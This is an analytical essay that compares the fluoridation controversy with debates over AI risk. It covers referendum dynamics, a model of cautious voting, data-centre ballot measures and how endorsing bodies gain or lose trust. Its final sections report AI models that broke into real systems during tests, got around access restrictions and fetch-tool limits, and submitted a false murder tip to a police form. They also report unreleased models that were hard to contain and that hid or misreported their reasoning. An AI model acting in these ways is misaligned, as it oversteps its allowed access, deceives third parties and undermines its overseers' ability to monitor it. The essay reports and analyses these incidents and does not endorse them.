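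Some of these reversals may have happened without anyone changing their mind. In British surveys, Rugg-Gunn and colleagues report, between two-thirds and three-quarters of people have consistently supported fluoridation, but many people do not feel strongly about it. Suppose 70% of a town's residents are mildly in favour and 30% are firmly against. If a fifth of the supporters vote and three-fifths of the opponents do, the opponents win:

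0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%

Special elections on fluoridation often have low turnout, which could explain some defeats. Most of the theories assume that voters changed their minds, but to show this, researchers would have to question the same voters before and after a campaign.

### Schooling, alienation and city hall

*The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (Martin, 1989) reviews three decades of these theories. One of the earliest came from Bernard and Judith Mausner, who found in 1955 that fluoridation's opponents were less likely to have finished high school. According to a historian of fluoridation writing in The Conversation, the Mausners concluded that people had not understood the science and had an "anti-scientific attitude".

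Six years later William Gamson found a more complicated pattern, in which people with a lot of schooling and people with very little both favoured fluoridation, and opposition was strongest in between. Other researchers found a similar pattern among cities, with poor and very rich cities adopting fluoridation more readily than middle-class ones.

Knowledge may still matter. *Helpful Lessons from CWF Referenda*, a page from the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, describes a study of more than 900 voting precincts in three large American cities. Support for fluoridation was 12 percentage points higher where health literacy was one standard deviation higher. But the study compared neighbourhoods, and those with high health literacy differ from others in many ways. People's schooling also changes little during a campaign, so a lack of it cannot explain why support collapses within weeks.

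Sociologists most often explained the opposition as alienation: people who felt powerless opposed fluoridation to hit back at the authorities. Researchers found support for this theory in interviews with opposition leaders, in the leaders' pamphlets and in small attitude surveys. But the leaders of a protest movement are rarely typical of everyone who votes with them. Alienation is also about as stable as a person's level of education. Voters who felt powerless in October had presumably felt powerless when they were polled in August, so alienation doesn't easily explain why support fell between the poll and the vote.

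Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal looked instead at local government, in a 1969 study of how more than 700 cities had handled fluoridation. Fluoridation did best where candidates ran under party labels and citizens had little direct say, and worst where elections were non-partisan and residents could easily force a referendum. This also counts against the alienation theory, because the cities that gave residents the most influence rejected fluoridation most often.

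Their finding helps predict which cities will fluoridate, but it does not explain why so many people vote no when they get the chance. It also fails in Europe, as Martin points out. Most European governments decided the matter administratively, without asking voters, and most decided against. Denmark's environment minister explained that questions about health and the environment "have not been and hardly can be clarified". Public confusion does not explain that decision, since a minister with expert advisers found the unsettled questions decisive.

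### The confusion hypothesis

Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered the explanation that best fits a sudden swing. During a campaign, voters hear conflicting claims from people who all appear to be experts. Most voters cannot tell how much more authority the American Dental Association has than, say, the American Academy of Nutrition. They notice only that experts disagree about safety, so they vote no because that looks safer.

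Campaigns and newspapers can make that disagreement look more even than it is. *Balanced Journalism Amplifies Minority Positions*, an analysis of news coverage of a plebiscite in Waterloo, Ontario, found that reporters were mostly neutral and wrote more about fluoridation's risks than its benefits. Armfield (2007), in *When public action undermines public health*, describes how, before a vote, one Australian council area distributed a leaflet that gave the two sides equal space. Armfield, who supports fluoridation, thinks councillors react as Sapolsky's voters do: they hear claims they are not qualified to judge, face pressure from a few committed activists, and decide not to fluoridate.

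Martin asks why opponents of fluoridation kept winning for decades while similar campaigns against the pasteurisation of milk faded. Sapolsky's theory doesn't obviously explain the difference, because campaigners could presumably have found a dissenting expert on milk too.

Expert dissent alone does not explain why doubt defeats fluoridation in one town but not in the next. Political scientists who favour the "community conflict" model attribute the difference to local leaders. In this model, an established group gets fluoridation onto the ballot with the help of officials. The campaign then draws in outsiders who feel it threatens their deepest values, and the argument turns nasty. Mayors and civic leaders fall silent to avoid trouble, and voters take their silence to mean that the proposal has lost its legitimacy. Under this model, disagreement among experts matters less than whether prominent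 local people keep speaking up for the measure.

A more basic problem is that fluoridation may not be unusual among referendums. Chadwick and colleagues cite a study of several countries that found opinion shifts about 50% more in referendum campaigns than in other elections. Voters in a referendum usually have no party label to guide them, and many observers have noticed that unsure voters tend to vote no. If support also falls for measures that scientists have no opinion on, expert dissent cannot be the only cause of the swing against fluoridation.

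### What the researchers took for granted

Martin's main objection to almost all of these studies is that the researchers assumed the science was beyond question, so they looked for something wrong with the people who voted no, such as ignorance, alienation or confusion. Hardly any of them examined the scientists who dissented. Martin found no social science study of fluoridation that cited Philip Sutton's 1960 critique of the early trials.

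In a 1977 survey, researchers asked people who had signed a petition against fluoridation whether they agreed with twelve statements, and concluded that its real opponents were misinformed. The researchers marked "disagree" as the correct response to the statement that nobody had thoroughly tested fluoride's long-term effects, and "agree" as the correct response to the statement that fluoridation could cut children's cavities by 50–60%. Later reviews cast doubt on both answers. Doull's committee was still asking for research on long-term exposure in 2006, and Cochrane's estimates of the benefit are far smaller.

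Martin also argued that a vote against fluoridation can be a reasoned choice. Someone can accept that fluoride probably helps teeth and still prefer tablets, because taking them is voluntary. Twenty years earlier, the Washington Post column *Public Finds Conflicts in Fluoridation Vote* (1969) had made a similar reply to Sapolsky. The columnist supported fluoridation but thought that voters were also expressing a view about liberty. As a compromise, the columnist proposed adding fluoride only in alternate weeks, so that objectors could store water from the weeks without it. The columnist guessed that very few people would bother, however they had voted.

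Martin is right that the older studies were one-sided, but his criticism does not refute the confusion hypothesis. Voters who cannot judge which experts are more reliable are in the same position whether or not the dissenters turn out to be right. "Caution" is a fairer word than "confusion" for their behaviour because it does not assume that they are mistaken.

In *From Evidence to Engagement*, Torwane, Ha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 opponents of fluoridation from the Fluoride Action Network's closed Facebook group, which has more than 85,000 members. Thirteen called fluoridation mass medication without consent, and 13 believed it carried health risks. Only one had high trust in mainstream science. Six would accept fluoridation if the public approved it in a genuine vote, while four would not accept it on any terms.

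These are committed activists with settled views, some of whom have campaigned for more than 20 years. Sapolsky's theory concerns the people who listen to them. The interviews show where the arguments come from, but not which ones persuade people who had never thought about fluoride before hearing them. The historian in The Conversation thinks that fears about health have influenced the public debate more than objections to compulsion have.

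### The cautious voter's arithmetic

The confusion hypothesis is easier to test as a decision rule. Let B be the benefit of fluoridation if the health authorities are right, H the harm if the critics are right, and p the chance that a voter gives the critics of being right. The voter rejects fluoridation if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit:

pH > (1 − p)B

Solving for p gives the level of doubt at which the voter switches:

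p > B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose the harm would be 20 times as large as the benefit, as it might seem to a parent who weighs damage to a child's brain against a few cavities. The voter then switches to opposing fluoridation when the probability of harm exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Such a voter can be 94% sure that fluoridation is safe and still sensibly vote against it.

| Harm if the critics are right, compared with the benefit | Doubt at which the voter switches to "no" |
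|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times as large | 17% |
| 20 times as large | 4.8% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |

The rule can reproduce the swing with small changes of mind. In a hypothetical town, a third of the voters think that the harm, if the critics are right, would be twice the benefit, a third think 20 times and a third 100 times. Before the campaign, every voter gives the critics a 2% chance of being right. Only the last group objects, so two-thirds are in favour. The campaign then raises that chance to 10% in every voter's mind. The middle group switches and the measure loses two to one, although every voter still thinks it is probably safe.

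Campaigners for fluoridation may therefore be right that the evidence is overwhelmingly on their side and still lose, because their opponents only have to keep doubt above a few per cent.

In its strongest form, though, the hypothesis predicts too much opposition. Voters who could not rank the experts would give each side a 50% chance of being right, and then even the third of the town that worries least would vote no. But two in five Portland voters said yes in 2013, so many people evidently give health agencies more weight than their critics, or else fear the possible harm much less.

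The tipping point also depends on how useful fluoridation seems. According to The Conversation, more than 40% of Canadians aged 12 to 19 have never had a cavity. If fluoridation seems half as useful as it once did, the tipping point in the example falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. Better dental health has therefore made fluoridation easier to defeat, even without new evidence of harm.

The rule also leaves out the objection that the activists in Torwane's interviews made most often. To include it, let C be how much a voter dislikes compulsory treatment in itself:

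pH + C > (1 − p)B

If C is larger than B, the voter rejects fluoridation even at p = 0, so no study of IQ or bone can change that decision. The Washington Post's alternate weeks were meant to reduce C without changing p. Sapolsky's theory covers voters for whom C is small. The number of such voters probably varies from town to town, which may be one reason the same campaign works in some places and not in others.

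### Whom doubt helps

Rejecting fluoridation usually leaves the water as it was, so it is hard to tell whether doubtful voters are avoiding a danger or avoiding a change. In a town that already fluoridates, voters who want to avoid fluoride have to choose a change. Waterloo was such a town, and it chose to remove the fluoride, so there, at least, suspicion of fluoride was stronger than attachment to the status quo.

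The default option is what happens if nobody makes a decision. It favors opponents of fluoridation even if voters have no preference for the familiar, because supporters need a majority, while opponents need only a tie or a postponement.

For AI the default varies from one decision to the next:

| Decision | What happens without approval | Whom doubt helps |
|---|---|---|
| A town votes on fluoridating its water | The water stays as it is | Opponents of fluoridation |
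| A town votes on rezoning land for a data centre | The land stays as it is | Opponents of the data centre |
| A legislature votes on slowing AI development | Development continues | AI developers |
| A regulator has to approve a model before release | The model stays unreleased | Critics of the developer |

An AI company doesn't need a referendum before it trains its next model, so when experts disagree about the danger, a legislator who waits for better evidence in effect chooses to let development continue. Paul Connett could use doubt to keep a town from starting fluoridation, but a critic of AI who raises just as much doubt about a developer's assurances can't stop a model's development or release unless a law makes release depend on those assurances.

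The same is true in reverse of scientists who dismiss the danger, such as Yann LeCun. They are dissenting from a warning, and the default already favours them, so they don't have to convince the public that AI is safe as long as lawmakers consider the matter unresolved.

They would have a much harder time if the public had a veto and used the cautious voter's rule. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the benefits of AI would be good switches from support to rejection at a risk of 4.8%, just below the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. If a famous sceptic persuades this voter to lower their estimate of the risk from 40% to 20%, the voter still rejects AI. A critic of fluoridation who raises a voter's doubt from 2% to 10% wins the vote with a smaller change. For cautious people, then, expert dissent should be much more effective against a reassurance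 claim than against a danger claim.

That prediction assumes that only one option looks dangerous. Health officials could never make unfluoridated water frightening, because the worst they could honestly warn of was tooth decay. Supporters of rapid AI development can argue that slowing down is also a grave risk, for instance because a hostile government might build the most powerful systems first. If voters think both disasters are equally likely and equally bad, caution gives them no reason to prefer either option, and they again choose the default.

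### The votes on data centres

Americans have had something like a veto over data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They had also favoured limits in all six local votes earlier in the year.

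Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures in favour of data centres. Nine of these 40 results were non-binding. Voters went the other way only in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

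The wording of the 41 measures allows a rough test of whether doubtful people prefer to keep the law as it is or the land as it is. They voted yes on 27 measures where that would keep a data centre out. If they simply voted no when in doubt, they should have defeated all 41. They were willing to change the law to keep the land as it was.

Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres by 10,321 to 1,362, and only another public vote can lift it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters rejected data centre development in November. That result was closer to Portland's vote on fluoride, though still more lopsided. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives,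 which fits Crain's finding that easy access to a referendum helps the opposition.

This resembles fluoridation in that a powerful institution proposes something technical, promises that it will benefit the community, and loses at the ballot box, but it differs in three important ways.

The voters' complaints had little to do with whether AI is safe. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land use. Someone who believes AI will cure cancer could still oppose a nearby data centre for these reasons. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

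There is also no sign that public opinion shifted. In October a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of people in Ohio already favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) shows how many communities had acted before election day. Ohio then voted on 21 of the 41 measures. Sapolsky tried to explain how a popular proposal becomes unpopular once the public hears experts argue. Data centres were unpopular in Ohio before the vote, so we can't use the result to judge whether expert disagreement would have turned people against them.

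Local leaders also departed from the community conflict model, in which officials start out in favour and go quiet. In Monterey Park, the city government referred the ban to the ballot. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race on the same day as the November votes, had campaigned on the issue and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Unlike Portland's voters, who had defied authority, voters who took their cue from politicians like Brown were following it.

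The cautious voter's arithmetic still fits the results reasonably well. A data centre can bring a town jobs and tax revenue, but most of the people who use the AI live somewhere else. The town's B is therefore small, while the noise and the strain on the power grid are local, so a little doubt about a developer's promises is enough to make "no" the better choice. This is only a plausible reading, because an ordinary dislike of large industrial buildings would produce the same votes.

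### How far a local veto reaches

Voters can keep added fluoride out of their town's water, but a town that rejects a data centre still gets the same AI as everybody else, because the company can build elsewhere. Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres. If enough places refused, companies would have to pay more for computing power or wait longer for it, which could slow AI development somewhat. But none of the November measures was about whether a company should train or release a particular model.

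Residents don't always get a vote on data centres either. Ballotpedia's April list, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, includes several failed attempts to get one. In Independence, Missouri, opponents petitioned against tax incentives for a data centre, but the city said its charter did not allow a referendum on the subject, and a judge agreed. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The November results come only from places where the question reached the ballot, so they probably overstate how hostile the average American town is to data centres.

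A petition can change which rules are in force before a referendum is held. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's rules on data centres were too weak submitted 700 signatures for a referendum. This would have suspended the rules for the five months before the vote. The council instead voted four to two to repeal them, and the mayor pointed out that it could pass them again at its next meeting.

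The city of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four pieces of land for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote and handed in 1,529, and in November voters defeated all four rezonings. A campaign for a statewide limit on large data centres in Ohio needed 413,487 signatures to reach the ballot. The bigger the decision, the more people opponents have to mobilise before doubt can have any effect, and a decision about AI development as a whole is bigger still.

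### Testing the prediction on AI risk itself

The votes on data centres confirm that people will use a veto when they have one. They don't show whether disagreement among experts about the danger of AI would change how anyone votes, which is the central question of the confusion hypothesis.

An experiment could address this directly by asking people to vote on an imaginary law that pauses the training of more powerful AI models. Half would read only a warning from a well-known scientist, and the other half would also read a statement from an equally well-known scientist who thinks the warning is absurd. Within each of these groups, half would be told that the pause begins only if voters approve it, and the other half that it is already in force and ends only if voters repeal it. With 400 people in each of the four resulting groups, the margin of error on the difference between any two would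 be about 7 percentage points.

If people follow the cautious voter's rule, hearing the sceptic should lower their estimates of the danger but hardly change their votes, and it should matter little whether the pause is already in force. If they prefer whatever already exists, the sceptic should strengthen support for carrying on when there is no pause, and for keeping the pause when there is one. The researchers should also ask each participant how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Otherwise they could not tell a voter who ignored the sceptic from one who believed the sceptic and still thought a 10% risk too high.

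## How endorsing bodies gain and lose trust

Endorsements exist for voters who cannot judge the evidence on fluoride but can judge the people who vouch for fluoridation. Someone trained to read 74 studies of fluoride and IQ hardly needs the CDC's opinion. Everyone else has to guess whether the CDC would have taken a different view if the studies had come out differently. If people suspect that it would have endorsed fluoridation anyway, the endorsement gives them no information, even if fluoridation is safe.

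### Endorsed before the trials had finished

The US Public Health Service and the American Dental Association endorsed fluoridation in 1950, five years into the Grand Rapids trial, which researchers had planned to run for about 15 years. Tooth decay in the city had already fallen sharply, but the oldest children who had drunk fluoridated water since birth were five, and permanent teeth start to come through at about six. Nobody had yet seen what a whole childhood of fluoridated water did to permanent teeth, or what several decades of it did to bone.

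The endorsers did have other evidence. Armfield recounts that earlier studies had linked natural fluoride in water to healthier teeth, and that many people in towns with such water had drunk it all their lives. Waiting until 1960 would also have meant ten more years of decay that officials thought they could prevent.

The early endorsement made the trial harder to finish. It left other towns little reason to wait, and when Muskegon decided to fluoridate, the researchers lost their comparison town with about nine years of the trial left. The endorsement also meant that a disappointing result would have embarrassed two national institutions.

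Supporters' language became more confident as the practice spread. In 1978 Consumer Reports said there was "no 'scientific controversy'" about fluoridation's safety and that the survival of a "fake controversy" was a triumph of quackery. In 2007, a year after Doull's committee published its long list of unanswered questions, Armfield quoted this approvingly and wrote that scientists had resolved the real debate decades earlier.

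Armfield could fairly reply that the committee was examining higher levels of fluoride. But someone who is told there is nothing to discuss, and then finds a National Academies report full of open questions, may stop believing the people who told them that. Rick North describes turning against fluoridation in roughly this way. If an endorser had said from the start "we think this is safe, and we are still studying bone", North would have found less that he hadn't already been told.

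### The refusal to debate

In *Studying the Fluoride Controversy*, Martin (2025) recalls articles in dental journals that advised supporters to decline public debates, because taking part would imply there were legitimate reasons to oppose fluoridation. Martin thought that supporters who refused looked arrogant.

Martin met the same reluctance in his own research. He wanted experts from both sides to comment on drafts of a book about the controversy. The first three opponents he asked agreed, but he had to ask a dozen supporters to find three who would.

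Martin's chapter appeared in *Fluoride Harm: Suppressed Science and Silenced Voices*, a collection by opponents of fluoridation. Hardy Limeback, the dentist who had sat on Doull's committee, edited it. Martin writes that he never set out to take a side, and that supporters treated him as an opponent because he took opponents seriously. Publishing in that book will not have changed their view of him. It doesn't make his account wrong, but supporters had no chance to answer it there.

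Armfield gives supporters' reasons for refusing to debate fluoridation in public. An opponent can make claims far faster than anyone can answer them. If supporters refuse, though, opponents call them condescending. Armfield and Martin agree that refusing looks bad, but disagree about whether taking part is worse.

Bone fractures show how lopsided such an exchange can be. "Fluoride breaks bones" takes two seconds to say, but an accurate reply takes longer because the evidence is mixed. The York reviewers had found 29 studies, of which four reported significantly more fractures with fluoridation, five reported significantly fewer and 20 found no significant difference. An article by an opponent named Kauffman seriously misreported this evidence. According to Armfield, it listed fractures among fluoridation's harms and cited just one study, from the group of four.

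Even the honest answer is awkward, though. If fluoride had no effect on bones, chance alone should have made only one or two of the studies significant:

29 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5

Nine results were significant, some in each direction, which suggests that other differences between the towns were distorting many of the results. Explaining this in a debate takes longer than making another accusation.

By 2007, however, a supporter who declined a debate was leaving the audience to opponents. Armfield looked at the first 20 results for "water fluoridation" on each of five search engines. Of the 100 results, 55 opposed fluoridation and 29 supported it. When he added the word "dangers", 97 were opposed. In Ireland, researchers judged 52% of 240 news items from one year around 2001 to be negative and 14% positive. These counts are old, and a search for dangers will naturally find people who believe in them.

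A written exchange, such as the one over IQ between Taylor's team and their critics, avoids most of this trouble because each side has time to check the other's sources.

### Waldbott, Schatz and the price of dissent

Opponents with scientific credentials are a particular threat to an endorsing body because, as Martin puts it, they "puncture the illusion of professional unanimity". Supporters can't dismiss a doctor with a list of publications as uninformed as easily as they can a worried parent.

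George Waldbott, an American doctor and researcher, was the best-known critic of fluoridation from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s. His 1965 book *A Struggle with Titans* described threats against dentists who opposed fluoridation, some of whom lost their registration, and dental journals that rejected critical papers in a suspicious pattern. A dossier on opponents listed Waldbott alongside far-right groups and health fanatics. Albert Schatz, a biochemist who helped discover the antibiotic streptomycin, confirmed to Martin that journals had returned some of his submissions unopened.

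Much of this evidence comes from the dissenters, who had an interest in being believed, and journals routinely reject bad papers. The unopened envelopes are harder to excuse, because an editor can't find fault with a paper without reading it. Martin believes there were many more cases than he documented. He may be right, but he doesn't count the dissenters who suffered no consequences or the supporters whose papers the same journals rejected.

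Punishing dissent can damage trust even where the majority is correct. Suppose that 5% of a profession publicly opposes fluoridation. If its members can speak freely, the true level of doubt is 5%. If three-quarters of the doubters keep quiet to protect their careers, the true level is 20%:

0.20 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05

An outsider sees the same 5% in both cases. Each credible report of a dentist losing registration makes the second case more plausible, so the profession's apparent agreement becomes weaker evidence, even for people who don't object to fluoride.

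Martin also found that the leading figures he interviewed in Australia were each consistently for or against fluoridation on four questions: its benefits, its risks, its ethics and who should decide on it. Nobody thought that fluoridation was very effective but unethical, although that is a consistent opinion. Some of this agreement is natural, because a person who thinks a practice is dangerous will probably also think it wrong to impose. But it gives a listener reason to wonder whether the experts on either side judged the risks independently of the other three questions.

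### When the official bodies split

For decades, until the spring of 2025, Americans who trusted the authorities knew what those authorities thought about fluoride. In March, Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, effective May 7, and Florida passed a ban in May. On April 7 the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a task force on fluoride and said he would ask the CDC to change its recommendation, according to KFF's *Fluoride Bans and Food Safety Doubts*. Kennedy's department oversees the CDC, and its layoffs had closed the CDC's oral health division days earlier.

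The EPA announced its own review at the same time. When it published the plan for that review in 2026, it described the work as part of the Trump administration's commitment to "Make America Healthy Again", as Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* reports. Supporters of fluoridation who see a campaign slogan in the announcement of a toxicity assessment may well doubt its findings in advance, much as opponents used to doubt the Surgeon General's.

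The American Dental Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics continued to support fluoridation. By the spring of 2025, 14 states had considered banning it or dropping their requirements for it. The dentists fought back, apparently with some success. Terrell (2026), an opponent of fluoridation, complained in *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down* that well-organised dental and public health groups had diluted or killed such bills. Her article ran that December in The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society.

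How people choose between quarrelling authorities depends partly on whom they trusted beforehand. In a KFF poll from January 2025, before Kennedy took office, 81% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats trusted him to make the right recommendations on health. But 84% of Republicans also trusted their own doctors, so the two groups must have overlapped a great deal:

81 + 84 − 100 = 65

So at least 65% of Republicans trusted both Kennedy and their doctor, who will often give opposite advice on fluoride. They resemble the voters Sapolsky had in mind, but with a cabinet member in place of the American Academy of Nutrition.

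The evidence so far suggests that fluoride has not become a partisan issue. *Fluoride across the world* (Dettori, Lingström and Campus, 2026) cites recent research in which parents' politics were linked to hesitancy about childhood vaccines but had no significant link to opposition to fluoride, either in water or from a dentist. Trust in Kennedy may be partisan, but some people who trust him may not adopt his views on fluoridated water.

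Because of the split, neither camp can appeal to the CDC's authority without explaining why it counted in one year and not in another. Campaigners against fluoridation argued for decades that an official endorsement proved nothing, and they now have high officials on their side. Supporters spent the same decades telling people to listen to the CDC, and would have to tell them to ignore it if it reversed its advice. Kennedy can point to new research, including the 2024 federal review, but that review's finding was about higher doses than towns add to their water.

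### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Officials often sound more certain than their evidence warrants because they fear that admitting doubt will make them lose the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

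In the first experiment, participants read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

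The table combines the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, compared with readers who saw no mention of uncertainty.

| How the text admitted uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

At these effect sizes, a random reader who was told about the uncertainty in words has about a 56% chance of trusting the source less than a random reader who wasn't told. The chance is about 51% when the uncertainty is given as a range, and it would be 50% if admitting uncertainty made no difference. Trust in the number itself drops more, but part of that drop is appropriate because an uncertain number deserves less trust than an exact one.

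The BBC experiment used a real article from October 2019. Some of its 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made no significant difference to how much readers trusted the figure or the statisticians. In the fourth experiment, on immigration, people hostile to immigration trusted the statistics less to begin with, but the mention of uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

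Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later found much the same with statistics about COVID-19. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports, from a survey of 10,519 people, that giving a range may slightly lower trust in a number but does not affect trust in its source.

Officials who prefer vague words to ranges therefore seem to be choosing the option that loses more trust. Anthropic's August argument that its models carried little risk relied on phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The experiments suggest that ranges would have reduced trust less, though van der Bles and colleagues tested figures about the past and present, while Anthropic was estimating the chance of future events.

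Unemployment is also an easy case, because it isn't something people ingest and British readers already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7. Older American research on environmental health risks, which is closer to fluoride, gave more mixed results. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range of estimates as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In one of those studies, about a third thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. In a town that already distrusts its health department, such reactions would probably be more common than they were among the BBC's readers.

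The opposite strategy, stating a consensus, also has modest benefits. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined dozens of experiments on subjects such as climate change and genetically modified food. Hearing that scientists agree raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific claim by only about 0.12. This strategy is unavailable for the danger of extinction from AI, because there is no consensus about it.

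Dettori and colleagues, who are dental researchers, argue that their profession should stop treating every question as misinformation and should separate established evidence from legitimate uncertainty and unsupported claims. They cite a survey of 1,042 American parents and other caregivers about the fluoride that dentists apply directly to teeth. Of these, 82.9% were hesitant about it by the survey's definition, but only 39.1% were opposed. Nearly everyone who was opposed was also hesitant, so about 45% of the sample was hesitant but not opposed.

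A definition that labels five-sixths of caregivers hesitant may be too broad, but a dentist who treats all of them as enemies of science will insult many who only had a question. Dettori and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their approach works better.

### Companies that vouch for their own products

Dentists who endorse fluoridation are recommending something that should reduce their own work, while AI developers vouch for products they sell. Developers' reassurances therefore deserve less trust than dentists', but their admissions of failure deserve more, because such admissions could drive customers away.

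Anthropic has made several such admissions. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that some of its most powerful models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have mistaken their real targets for part of a simulation.

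Six weeks later Anthropic took back part of that explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote while working. Anthropic now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that nothing was real. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" and blamed its wish to publish quickly. Like the endorsers of 1950, Anthropic had been too confident before the investigation was over, but it published its own correction within weeks.

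The next disclosure, on October 9, covered less serious behaviour. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described cases in four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
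- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but outsiders mostly cannot check this because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

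More details of one case became public because the police talked about it. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not rule out sending forms. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

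The police website marked the false murder tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so they spent no time on it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Their complaint covers both poor monitoring, if a company takes weeks to notice a false tip, and slow disclosure, if it notices the tip but waits to report it.

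Anthropic promised to adjust its training and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring worked. Switching off access must have made some tests less realistic, so the company gave something up. It also means that Anthropic did not yet trust its monitoring, and METR's reviewers had doubts about it too.

### Accusations of motive

The darker view of the companies is that they hide danger for profit, and some of their own staff fear this. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources told her that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible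 to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Employees worried that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The spokesperson gave the example of a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. Both replies are reasonable, and neither contradicts the employees.

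We can't tell from the report what share of the staff agrees with its two dozen anonymous sources, and staff with doubts have the most reason to call a journalist.

The companies are also accused of the opposite, exaggerating danger for attention or advantage. Describing a model as "too powerful to release" can be good advertising as well as a warning, particularly for a company with shares to sell, as Anthropic now has. Strict safety rules could also burden smaller rivals more than the companies that proposed them, which is why an adviser to President Trump dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture".

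Each side in the fluoridation dispute pointed to commercial interests on the other side. Some opponents said the aluminium industry had promoted fluoridation to make its waste look wholesome. Armfield noted that the opposition included companies selling bottled water, water filters and alternative medicine.

Martin found that "cynical self-interest" explained very little, because the campaigners he met on both sides were sincere. One dentist had wept as a young man when he had to pull all of a child's teeth. But Martin thought fluoridation had given dentistry scientific prestige, and that campaigning against sugar instead would have put dentists in conflict with the food industry. A profession can drift towards the convenient position without any of its members lying. The same could easily happen at an AI company, where thousands of employees may sincerely believe theirs is the right company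 to build a dangerous technology.

A company that hides danger would keep quiet about incidents nobody else had noticed, and one that exaggerates danger as advertising would publish incidents that made its models look formidable. Publishing the false murder tip fits neither accusation, because the police had not noticed it and a small model inventing a witness statement is embarrassing, not impressive.

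That is modest evidence of good faith, but a company might also admit small failures so that people believe it when it plays down large ones. METR had seen unpublished examples that were less flattering than the public evidence, so the public evidence is somewhat selective, whatever the reason.

### Whether candour paid

Anthropic's October disclosure first brought it a weekend of bad press. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), mentioned neither the spam filter nor the minimal impact. A Reuters story, which CP24 ran as *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026), called the false tip the latest case of an AI model "going rogue". The police had objected to the delay, but the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* described the "rogue behavior"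 as what they found unacceptable. A developer that had found similar incidents and said nothing would have had less bad press over those few days.

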